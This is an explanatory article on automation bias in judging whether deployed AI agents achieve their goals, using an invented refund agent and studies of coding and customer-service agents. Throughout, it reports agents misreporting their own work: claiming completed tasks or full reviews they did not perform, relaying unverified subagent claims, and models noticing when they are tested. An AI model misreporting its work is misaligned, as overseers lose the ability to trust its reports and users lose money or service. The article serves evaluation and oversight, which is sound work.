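# Automation bias in judging whether a deployed AI system achieved its goals

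## What is being judged, and where automation bias enters

Automation bias is people's tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary evidence or their own judgement. Psychologists studying aircraft cockpits named it in the 1990s. The bias now makes it harder for people to judge whether an AI system is doing what they deployed it to do.

The question is whether an AI system achieved its goals in live use, when it was doing real work for real users, rather than in testing before release. The evaluator is the person or team who answers this question by looking across many cases. The easiest evidence for the evaluator to get is what the system produces as it works, including its own statements that it has finished a task. People who check such evidence tend to accept it. If the evaluator then counts their acceptances as successes, the system can look better than it is, even though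 everyone acted in good faith.

The question of what is being judged is most pressing for agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions, such as editing files or changing records, as well as answering. When a system only answers, the reader sees everything it produced, but an agent's work is in a file or a bank account, and the reader sees a message about it.

### Output, self-report, outcome and goal

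In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order, checks the refund policy and calls the payment tool. It then tells the customer that the refund has been processed and closes the ticket as resolved. But the payment tool had returned an error, and the shop's ledger, which records money paid out, shows no refund for this customer.

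The agent's output is the message. Its self-report is the statement, in the message and again in the closed ticket, that it completed the task. The outcome is what happened as a result, which here is that the customer has not received the money. The goal is what the shop wanted from the agent, which is that customers with a valid claim get the right amount within a reasonable time and customers without one get nothing. A false success is a self-report that the task is complete when it is not.

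In this case, the output and the self-report are nearly the same words, which is one reason people confuse them. They are easier to tell apart in programming, where the output is code and the self-report is a line beneath it claiming that all the tests pass. Outcome and goal can also differ. Suppose the ledger did hold a payment, but the agent had paid twice the price of the kettle, or had paid for one that the customer dropped. The shop would not have got what it wanted, even though the money moved.

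*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes the same distinction for a flight-booking agent. The agent's last message may say that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The guide's example test for a refund agent checks the refund record and looks for evidence that the agent verified the customer's identity and kept the amount within a limit. In an engineering post on testing agents, the software company Salesforce likewise recommends checking refunds in the billing system rather than the chat transcript, and also checking whether anything changed that should not have. Salesforce is a vendor in this market, but the advice does not depend on trusting the vendor, since the billing system is a separate record that anyone with access can read.

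Besides the message and the ledger, there is the trace, which records the agent's steps, tool calls and stated reasons. In the kettle case, the trace contains the payment tool's error, so a person who read all of it could find the failure. Ground truth is the best available answer to whether the agent achieved the task, based on evidence that does not rely on the agent's own account. For refunds, the ledger provides much of the ground truth, but it can't establish whether the customer had a valid claim. Much AI work has no ledger. For example, nobody keeps an independent record of whether a summary of a legal file left out the important clause, so the evaluator has to rely on people's judgement.

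The shop's agent reports 10,000 cases a month as successful. (All figures about the shop are invented.) That number counts the agent's own reports, so it doesn't show how many of the refunds were issued or how many of them the shop owed.

### Why tests before release do not settle it

The shop could not count on finding all this out before launch, because tests cover only the requests their writers thought of. Real customers ask about three orders in one message, attach the wrong receipt and change their minds halfway through. Tests before release still catch a lot. Anthropic describes how teams without them wait for complaints, reproduce each fault by hand, fix it and hope that nothing else broke.

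The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between AI systems' test results before release and their behaviour in the real world. One cause it gives is that nobody can foresee every way in which a general-purpose system will fail. In one study it cites, language models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false beliefs, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmark tests as more reliable models did. In a medical study it also cites, models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Both studies examined answers rather than actions, so they apply to a refund agent only by analogy. The report also finds that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real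 use. This finding applies directly to agents, and it makes good conduct in a test weaker evidence of good conduct in real use.

Conditions also change after launch. The payment provider may change its error codes, the shop may rewrite its refund policy before Christmas, or the supplier may replace the underlying model with a newer one. A test run in March shows only how the system performed then, under the conditions at the time.

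The same agent, given the same request twice, may succeed once and fail once. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. A single pass in testing is therefore weak evidence that the agent will succeed for a later customer with the same problem.

The US standards institute, NIST, takes much the same view of live use. In announcing a report on the subject, it called monitoring after release crucial because AI systems have properties that make their behavior variable and unpredictable. The report (NIST, 2026) is based on three practitioner workshops and a literature review, and it mostly lists gaps, barriers and open questions. There is fairly broad agreement that evidence from live use is needed, but the methods for getting it are unsettled.

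### Automation bias and the errors it produces

Much of the evidence from live use depends on reviewers, who judge individual cases. Automation bias leads them to make two kinds of error. Skitka defines both plainly in *Automation*, a report to NASA on several years of experiments.

A commission error happens when people follow an automated system's directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. In reviewing AI work, this means accepting or acting on a wrong output. In the kettle case, the reviewer might read "refund processed", find the message polite and clear, and approve it without opening the ledger. Or the reviewer might open the ledger, see no payment, and decide that the ledger must be slow to update. The second error is more troubling because the reviewer saw the contrary evidence.

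An omission error happens when people miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose the refund agent flags low-confidence cases and reviewers check only those. If the agent pays the wrong customer and its trace shows no uncertainty, the case isn't flagged and nobody reviews it.

Complacency is the related habit of checking a system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. A reviewer who opened the ledger for every case in the first week, but opens it for almost none after two months without apparent problems, may have become complacent. Checking less often is sensible when a system is reliable, but the same drop in checking could be negligent if the agent fails often. A reviewer who sees only the agent's own reports cannot easily tell how often it fails.

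Researchers long treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review that tried to bring them together, concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It found complacency in experts as well as novices, and reported that simple practice does not overcome it. Bengio and colleagues note that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

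### Where the idea came from

Bainbridge (1983) described the underlying difficulty in *Ironies of Automation*, before the term "automation bias" existed. She wrote about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate what they can, then leave the operator to do the rest and watch the automation.

Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken, and operators do not monitor automation effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring a written log does not fix this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

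Bainbridge thought another irony more serious. Designers install the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working, which she called "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster and by more exact criteria, the operator cannot verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough for the task to begin with, it is unclear how far that judgement can be relied on.

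The shop's reviewers can do their task because they don't have to keep pace with the refund agent and can consult a ledger. But like the operator, they face a long run of mostly correct work, and their clicks on "approve" can become as meaningless as the numbers in the operator's log. Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can camouflage a failure until it is beyond control, and she said that automatic systems "should fail obviously". An agent that closes a failed refund as resolved makes the failure hard to notice.

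Her paper presents an argument rather than an experiment. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their collaborators ran the experiments in the 1990s, working with NASA's Ames Research Center. Their 1996 paper, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, already had "automation bias" in its subtitle. *Automation bias*, their study of pilots flying simulated scenarios, described the phenomenon as recently documented and traced the errors to the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that the pilots took the cue as a shortcut and stopped looking for other information.

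Skitka reports an experiment in which 80 undergraduates did simplified flight tasks, some with an automated aid that announced events and some without. The experimenters told the students with the aid that it could be wrong but that their gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce six events, these students missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. When it gave six wrong directives, they followed an average of 3.92. They underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 81% when it was 94%. They did better overall than the students without it because it was usually right. Students' error rates on a simulator are weak evidence of how often a trained refund reviewer will err, but the experiment shows that warning people an aid is fallible and giving them accurate instruments is not enough to prevent them from missing events or following wrong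 directives.

### Where the bias enters the verdict

In the refund shop, automation bias can distort the verdict on the agent at three points.

1. **Users accept wrong work.** The customer with the cracked kettle reads that the refund has gone through, believes it and never checks the bank statement. No complaint arises. An evaluator who tracks complaints sees a satisfied customer.
2. **Reviewers approve wrong cases.** The shop sends some cases to staff, who see the request and the agent's reply. The reply reads well, and they approve it.
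3. **The evaluator reads the approvals as proof of success.** Reviewers approved nearly everything and few customers complained, so the evaluator concludes that the agent nearly always achieves its goal.

The evaluator's error matters most here because it carries mistakes in individual decisions into the measurement of the system. If a reviewer wrongly approves the kettle case, one customer loses a refund and may write again. If an evaluator then counts that approval as a success, the mistake enters the figure the shop will use to decide whether to raise the agent's spending limit, give it other work or cut the number of reviewers.

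An approval rate depends on how often the agent is right and how often reviewers accept work that is wrong. A good agent under careful review can therefore have the same approval rate as a worse agent under careless review. As reviewers tire or come to trust the agent, approvals go up and the agent seems to improve, even if its work hasn't. If the organization responds by reducing review, it removes people who might have noticed the errors.

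Collecting more cases does not correct for automation bias. Random errors tend to even out over many cases, but automation bias pushes reviewers towards acceptance, so a very large sample gives a very precise but wrong answer. Some reviewers instead reject correct work, perhaps because they distrust AI, and in some teams this could outweigh automation bias. You can't tell from the approval rate alone which error is larger.

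Approvals can also be mistaken for independent evidence. An approval based on the agent's message only repeats the agent's self-report, but an evaluator who would never take the agent's word for its own success may readily take the word of twenty reviewers. Organisations are as exposed to this as individuals. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University, describes how both can favour a system's output despite contradictory information, and it looks for causes at three levels, one of which is the organisation.

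The refund shop's evaluator therefore starts with 10,000 self-reports a month, a set of approvals that may partly repeat them, and a complaints file that is short for reasons nobody has checked. None of these three sources shows which customers had a valid claim and which of those customers got their money.

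## Deciding in advance what would count as success

The refund shop's evaluator should decide what success means before reading any of the agent's messages. Someone who starts by reading a few hundred polite, well-organised replies can easily define success by what those replies do well, such as tone, speed and closed tickets. Writing the definition down also makes it harder to quietly relax it after a bad month.

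The definition needs five entries: the intended outcome, the time by which it must hold, the source used to check it, the rules the agent may not break, and the result that would count as failure. An invented example for the refund agent follows.

| Entry | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Intended outcome | A customer with a valid claim has the right amount back. A customer without one gets no money and an accurate explanation. |
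| Deadline | Five working days after the customer's first message |
| Source | The payment provider's ledger, for the amount and date. For whether the claim was valid, the decision of a staff member who has the order, the photos and the policy but not the agent's decision. |
| Rules | Check the customer's identity before opening an order. Pay only to the original payment method. Get staff approval above £200. State the policy accurately. |
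| Failure | One case fails if the amount or the recipient is wrong, the money is late, the agent refused a valid claim, or it broke a rule. The agent fails for the month if more than 3% of a random sample of cases fail. |

The cracked kettle case fails under this definition, however good the message was, because the ledger shows no payment by the fifth day. Correctly refusing a refund counts as success. If the shop had defined success only as "issue refunds", an agent that paid everybody would have scored perfectly.

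Some cases will have no answer, for example because the customer never sent a photo. The evaluator should report these as unknown, since adding them to the successes would count missing evidence in the agent's favor. Staff make mistakes with refunds too, and the shop can't tell whether the 3% limit is strict or generous until it has scored some of their old cases by the same table.

### Counting output instead of outcomes

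In software development, a measure of output can differ greatly from the outcome people care about. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It estimated how their work changed after they adopted AI coding tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

Developers who had adopted every generation of tool produced about 17 times as many lines of code. They also made 180% more commits (saved sets of related changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases (versions for others to use).

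The gain shrank again before it reached users. Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new applications rose overall, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not increase in any of the four. MIT Sloan, reporting on the study in September 2026, also noted no corresponding increase in downloads or user reviews.

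Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gain in releases mainly to the human work that remains, since somebody still has to review the changes and prepare a release. The smaller gain doesn't imply that the tools wrote bad code. The researchers could judge quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, and new applications may need longer to find users. Their data also leave out most software that companies build for internal use. Still, a manager who counted commits would have reported that output nearly tripled, when the gain in releases was modest.

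The evaluator shouldn't always pick the most distant outcome, because the further an outcome is from the agent's work, the more other things affect it. The shop ultimately wants loyal customers, but loyalty also depends on its prices and the quality of its kettles. The ledger entry is a better test of the agent because it can fairly be attributed to the agent's work.

Teams often judge a system by its output because outcomes arrive late or never. *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring* (Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi, 2022) reports interviews with 13 practitioners, one of whom said their team used "prediction drift", a change over time in the pattern of a model's predictions, as a proxy for performance. Drift is worth investigating, but a refund agent that wrongly refuses the same share of valid claims every month shows no drift.

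### Counting silence as a resolution

This problem also arises in customer-service software. Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation that its customer-service agent, Fin, resolves, and its documentation defines two kinds of resolution. In a confirmed resolution, the customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves without asking for more help, and Intercom treats 24 hours of silence as leaving.

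Intercom's documentation states that if a customer is frustrated with the answer and leaves, Intercom counts a resolution and bills for it, unless Fin detected the frustration and passed the conversation to a person. According to Sher in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom also counts a resolution when a customer asks for more help or for a human, but gives up while Fin is collecting information that its settings require first.

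As safeguards, Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help, and it doesn't count silence after a clarifying question as a resolution. Sher's *Fin AI Agent reporting* explains that a business can also report the two kinds of resolution separately, and any evaluator using these numbers should start by doing that. Even a confirmed resolution proves little about whether an action was carried out, though, because the customer with the cracked kettle might well answer "Ok thanks" when told that a refund is on its way, whether or not one had been issued.

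Zendesk, another supplier of customer-service agents, set a stricter rule in May 2026. It waits 72 hours, then has a language model read the conversation and judge whether the agent satisfied the request. Conversations that fail this check go into a separate category that doesn't use up the customer's paid allowance. But the model reads only the text of the conversation, which looks fine in the kettle example.

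These are billing rules, and a supplier that charges per conversation needs a rule that software can apply within days. Problems arise when a business reports the billing count as its success rate.

It is unclear how often silence hides a failure, and the evidence is anecdotal. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, evidueMaker (2026) asked about this on Intercom's user forum. One user with about 2,000 conversations a month had audited them and typically found only a handful that Fin had counted as resolved while the customer was still struggling, mostly because the customer hadn't followed good advice. That suggests silence may be a tolerable measure for simple questions. Another user pointed out that silence is much weaker evidence once the agent takes actions, because a customer can leave happy whether or not the refund went through. Several people in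 the thread were building or promoting tools for this problem, so they had a stake in raising the concern.

The thread contains a usable procedure. The business exports the resolved conversations, then checks its email, phone and chat records for further contact from the same customers within 72 hours and within seven days. It has to match records by customer, because a customer who switches channels gets a new conversation number. Someone then reads a sample of the matches to see which are about the original problem and which are about a new one.

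### Reaching the right result by breaking the rules

Suppose the agent refunds the right amount to the right customer but never checks the customer's identity. The ledger shows a success, but the next person to ask for that refund may be a thief, and the agent will pay them too.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this a corrupt success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) treats corrupt and false successes as separate populations, the first a risk to policy compliance and the second a risk to users' trust. Checking the ledger reveals only false successes, which is why the shop's definition has an entry for rules.

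Cao and colleagues measured corrupt success on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle airline and retail requests, including refunds, from simulated customers. The benchmark mainly checks the end result, such as the state of the database. They kept a success only if it also passed six yes-or-no checks:

- The agent's actions followed the company's policy.
- It described the policy accurately.
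- It did what it claimed to have done.
- It reported data, such as prices, correctly.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's direct questions.

A reported success no longer counted if it failed any check, and between 27% and 78% of them failed at least one, depending on the model and the type of task. On retail tasks, the success rate fell from 79% to 58% for OpenAI's GPT-5, from 68% to 16% for Mistral-Large-3, and from 61% to 27% for Kimi-K2-Thinking. Mistral-Large-3 ranked above Kimi-K2-Thinking before the checks and below it afterward, so a business choosing between the two by benchmark score would have picked the one that broke more rules.

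In one airline case, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. The agent looked up her record, which listed her as a regular member, but called her a Gold member in its handover note to a human colleague. The database hadn't changed, so the benchmark recorded a success. The colleague would have seen a professional summary and had every reason to grant Gold-level compensation. In another case, a customer agreed to pay $69, but the agent charged $209.

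A language model, again GPT-5, made the six checks, so the figures depend on its judgement. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes it flagged and agreed with about 94% to 95% of the flags. That is reassuring about the violations it reported, but reading only flagged cases can't reveal any it missed. Newer models have replaced GPT-5, and the figures shouldn't be read as rates for current agents or real customers.

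The strict rule also has a drawback, because it treats a misquoted baggage allowance as harshly as an unauthorised payment. The shop's table is equally strict. A more practical version might have two lists, one of breaches that cancel a success and one of breaches the evaluator counts separately.

The study also shows that a fixed definition of success can be wrong. In one task, the agent correctly refused to cancel or change a ticket and offered the customer a new booking, which the policy allowed. The customer accepted, but the simulation ended before the agent could make the booking, and the benchmark recorded a success. If the agent had booked the flight, the benchmark would have recorded a failure, because its designers had assumed that nothing in the database should change. Real customers will expose similar gaps in the shop's table. The evaluator should then amend the table openly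 and rescore earlier cases under the new version, so that the chart doesn't compare months scored under different rules.

### Ranking the sources of ground truth

The source entry needs the most thought, because a weak source can invalidate the rest of the table. The list below ranks sources from most to least independent, based on how easily the agent's own account could influence the answer.

| Source | In the refund shop | Cost | Delay |
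|---|---|---|---|
| Direct check of records | The payment provider's ledger | Low per case, once someone has linked the ledger to the tickets | Days, until the payment settles |
| Later outcomes | The customer writes again, or disputes the charge with the bank | Moderate, because someone has to match customers across channels | Days to months |
| Comparison group without the system | Staff handle a random share of the requests | High, because the shop pays for that work and needs many cases | Weeks to months |
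| Expert judgement made without seeing the system's answer | A senior staff member decides from the photos and the policy whether the claim was valid | High per case | Minutes of work for a refund, days for a research paper, plus the wait for the expert |
| User feedback | Ratings, thanks and complaints | Very low | Hours to days |

Records take priority only if someone or something other than the agent writes them. The ledger qualifies because the payment provider creates its entries, but the ticketing system doesn't because the agent closes the tickets itself.

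Later outcomes rank lower because a customer who believes the agent's message has no reason to complain.

A comparison group can show whether the agent made any difference, which the other sources leave open. If 96% of customers got the right refund with the agent and 97% got it from staff (invented figures), the agent's result is ordinary. The comparison is reliable only if the groups are similar, and the safest way to make them similar is for the shop to assign requests at random. Demirer and colleagues couldn't assign coding tools to developers, so they matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. They went back a year because many apparent non-users in the same week might have been using AI privately. They also applied their method to coding tools without AI, to check that it didn't find an effect of AI where there was none. Even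 so, early adopters may differ from their matches in ways that activity records don't show.

Expert judgement ranks below these because experts make mistakes and disagree, but it is the best option available for some questions, such as whether a customer dropped the kettle. The shop would therefore use the ledger for every case and expert judgement for a random sample.

User feedback comes last because most customers know only what the agent told them, few leave a rating, and people's idea of a correct answer can shift during a task. A five-star rating shows mainly that the customer liked the message. Feedback is still useful for finding problems, since a complaint about a missing refund takes a minute to check against the ledger.

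### How ground truth gets contaminated

A source can look independent and still carry the system's influence. This happens in at least three ways.

The most common risk in an office is that an evaluator will judge the AI against final decisions that people made after seeing its answers. Suppose that the refund agent decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong (invented figures). Staff review every decision after seeing the agent's answer, correct 40 of the errors and approve the rest. The shop stores the final decisions, and a year later an evaluator compares the agent's decisions with them, finds 40 disagreements and reports an accuracy of 96%. The true figure is 90%. If the staff had corrected nothing, the agent would have scored 100%. The remedy is to record whether the person making each decision had seen the agent's answer, and to judge the agent only against decisions by people who hadn't.

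People's actions can also change the outcome that a system predicts. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes a case from the 1990s, when researchers trained models on hospital records to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned that having asthma lowered a patient's risk. The pattern in the records was real, but it existed because doctors knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients. A hospital that followed the model could have sent these patients home without the care that had kept them alive. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the mistake, because the same treatment had shaped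 those records.

In that case doctors acted on their own judgement. A warning system creates the same difficulty whenever it works as intended. It warns that a patient is about to deteriorate, staff treat the patient, the patient recovers, and the warning looks like a false alarm in the record. One answer is to run the system silently for a while, so that nobody acts on its warnings, and compare them with what happens to patients under ordinary care.

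Third, some decisions prevent anyone from learning whether they were right. A bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if it made the loan. When the refund agent pays an invalid claim, the shop may discover the mistake when the supposedly broken kettle comes back intact. But refusing a valid claim leads to no payment or return, and the customer may just shop elsewhere. The ledger is accurate in both cases, yet it makes an over-strict agent look good. The evaluator therefore has to include some refusals in the sample and have someone decide those claims afresh.

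### Who is fit to judge

To judge whether a refund was correct, a person needs to know the policy and have access to the ledger. For more open-ended work, it is harder to find someone who can tell a sound result from a merely plausible one.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, dealt with this by having researchers grade AI agents on questions the researchers had already spent months answering. The team took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each question went to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. The graders had written the original papers, so they had formed their own answers before seeing the agents'.

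The agents did well when measured by output. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two complete papers, with almost no human help on the engineering. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to poorly chosen data, conclusions that the evidence didn't support and writing that was hard to follow.

One agent's task was to design a detector for a certain kind of change in data. When its early attempts failed, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. A reader new to the subject might have accepted this as a finding. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called the step from a few failed signals to no possible signal "a huge leap". Here too, if success had been defined in advance as either a working detector or specified evidence that none was possible, the agent's paper would not have qualified.

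The agents also had AI reviewers, which named many of the same faults. But the reviewers listed the fatal faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave both kinds similar weight. Much of what an expert contributes is knowing which faults are fatal, and general expertise in the field may not be enough to judge that. Kirgis and colleagues point to two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject.

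These judges had weaknesses too. They knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own approaches to defend, and were co-authors of the evaluation, whose core team includes people known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. Two papers are also a very small sample, though a second run on one of the questions, with a different model and software, reproduced most of the failures. Kirgis and colleagues disclosed these problems and published the reviews. They had also asked twelve collaborators for predictions before sharing any results. The median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, so rejection was expected but not certain.

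The refund shop can spend less on judges by using the senior staff who decided such claims before it deployed the agent. Some of them may fear for their jobs and judge the agent harshly, which is another reason to have them decide each claim before they see the agent's answer. Neither the supplier, which may earn money for every resolved case, nor the manager who chose the agent should do the scoring.

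## Weighing the system's own report of success

The ranking of sources for the refund shop leaves out the agent's statement that it has finished, because that statement is what the evaluator is checking. It is still the first evidence anyone sees. It comes with every case without extra work, and a two-sentence report can cover what would take half an hour to reconstruct from the trace. The shop gets 10,000 of these reports a month and needs to know how much to trust them.

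Most of the research concerns coding agents, whose sessions leave a log of commands, file changes and tool responses. Researchers can therefore compare what an agent wrote about its work with what it did. The rates of misreporting they found may not apply to refund agents, but the same kinds of misreporting probably occur, since a refund agent also ends its work with a short message saying the job is done.

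### Four ways a report goes wrong

An agent can do real work and still leave a requirement unfinished. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wanted changes delivered to an existing pull request (a proposal to merge code into a project). The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the main repository, while the pull request drew on a branch in a contributor's own copy of the repository. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts.

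Some reports describe checks that the agent never ran. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 to vet 240 mathematical proofs. In one run it opened one proof, then wrote that it had read all 240 in full. The researchers had planted errors in three of the proofs, and the agent reported none of them.

An agent may also treat a passing test as proof that everything works. In another case from Yang and colleagues, a user wanted to stop a plugin from hanging at startup. The agent rebuilt the plugin and tested it alone, with a stand-in for the program it belonged to. The plugin loaded in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user it should start normally. The user immediately tried again, and the plugin hung. The test result was accurate, but the test had left out the services the plugin needed to work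 with.

An agent can also introduce errors by giving part of a job to a second agent, called a subagent, and passing on the subagent's answer without checking it. In one case, a user's audio player made no sound, and a subagent suggested that one component might not be receiving any audio. The main agent told the user as fact that the component carried no audio, although nothing it had observed singled out that component as the cause.

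Developers acknowledge these failures in their system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. As Smyth and colleagues note, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its 2026 cards for Claude 5 models. In the Claude Opus 5 card, the company acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. A company has little reason to invent faults in its own product, so these admissions are good evidence that the problem exists, though they don't show how often customers will encounter it.

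All four can happen in the refund shop. The agent might refund the kettle but forget the delivery charge, or write that it checked the customer's identity when it never called the identity service. It might conclude that the money arrived because the payment tool accepted the request. A subagent that screens for fraud might write "no obvious concerns", which the main agent then reports as "claim verified".

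### What agents report about work they skipped

Smyth and colleagues measured how often agents claim work they haven't done. They wrote five review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or turning a software team's backlog into a plan. Each job involved 100 to 519 files, with one to four planted defects. They ran twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, 20 times each on every job. One model refused three of the jobs, which left 1,140 runs.

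The test counted a file as opened if even one line found only in that file reached the agent or one of its subagents. For the eight proprietary models, the researchers also confirmed that the model could take in all the files in a job at once. The prompts did not encourage cheating, and they asked the agents to say how they had scoped their review.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
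|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and said so | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, they either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unopened files. That rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. More capable models opened more files in some cases, but Smyth and colleagues found no sign that they were more likely to disclose the files they had skipped.

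Omissions deserve as much attention as false statements. In 66% of its incomplete runs, Grok 4.6 didn't mention that the review was incomplete. It explicitly claimed a complete review in only about another 10%, compared with 64% for Claude Sonnet 5, so it would look honest by comparison if only false claims were counted. In one run on a payments service, GPT-5.6 Terra reported that the agent had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". That was true, but a reader would naturally assume that the agent had also read them, and it had never opened 85 of them.

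The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of them were reviewing proofs, where the defects were hardest to find. An evaluator who scored only the defects found would have ranked these agents last, even though the false claims did more harm by giving the user a reason to stop looking.

In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents. Requiring them raised the share of planted defects that agents reported from 50% to 70%. Among reviews that were still incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%. But because far fewer reviews were incomplete, misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs. An organization that wanted fewer misleading reports would therefore require subagents, but it would have more reason to distrust any report that covers unfinished work.

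These rates come from demanding jobs and shouldn't be taken as the rate for agents in general. The researchers built large collections of files with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. Claude Opus 4.8 also sorted the incomplete runs into the three kinds of report. It gave the same answer all eight times for 91% of them, which shows that its verdicts were consistent but not that they were correct.

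### How often it happens in real sessions

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real coding sessions. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, then a second pass to discard those that the conversation didn't support. That left 16,118 episodes of what they call misalignment. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported the status of its own work. This figure is easy to misquote because it is a share of the misalignment episodes, not of all sessions.

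The 22.58% is therefore the share of misalignment episodes that involved a false report, not the share of sessions. It corresponds to about 3,640 episodes, which would cover less than 18% of the sessions even if each came from a different one. The share of all reports that were wrong can't be calculated from this figure, because the researchers didn't count the accurate ones.

The true number of false reports could still be higher than Tang and colleagues found, because they could count an episode only if the developer noticed the problem and said so in the conversation. They would have missed any false report that the developer believed, which automation bias would make more likely, and any that the developer noticed but fixed without comment. Over the period they studied, which ran to April 2026, the overall rate of misalignment fell, while inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share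 of what remained.

Yang and colleagues took a closer look at what these false reports contain. They started from 1,221 of the passages that Tang's team had labelled as inaccurate self-reports and kept those in which the user challenged a claim and the agent then conceded it. They could settle exactly what was wrong with 339 claims:

- Overstated task success accounted for 235 claims, or 69.3%. These included unfinished requirements, behaviour that failed under a promised condition, and partial checks presented as proof.
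- Misreported observations accounted for 45 claims, or 13.3%. One agent created four to-do files beside an existing six and reported a total of fourteen.
- Faulty technical explanations accounted for 42 claims, or 12.4%.
- Misattributed evidence accounted for 28 claims, or 8.3%. One agent reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check had been run on an older version.

Some claims belong to more than one group. The 69.3% is a share of claims already known to be wrong, so it doesn't show how common false claims are. To measure that, the researchers checked 435 work reports from a separate random sample of sessions against the records. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57.

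That rate is high, but it doesn't mean that 37% of the tasks failed, because a miscounted to-do list counts as much as a fix that never reached customers. The sessions came from developers who work on public projects and agreed to share their logs, and Yang and colleagues present the figure as a description of their sample, not an estimate for coding agents in general.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports a much lower figure because it uses a much stricter test. It found that agents severely oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions, counting a case as severe only if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, such as an untested change going live. The two figures are compatible, since one covers any unsupported claim in a report and the other covers only the worst sessions. All three studies drew on the same public collection of sessions, SWE-chat, so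 their agreement that the problem exists is weaker support than three separate samples would give.

### Reports during a task

The shop may also want to know how a case is going before it ends. Its ticketing software could use the agent's reported status to decide when to chase a payment, alert a person or close the ticket. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tested whether models can report this status reliably.

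The researchers used the telecom tasks in τ²-bench and told each agent to end every message to the simulated customer with one of four tags. The tags meant that the agent was gathering information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had finished. The researchers worked out the right tag by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and reading its state.

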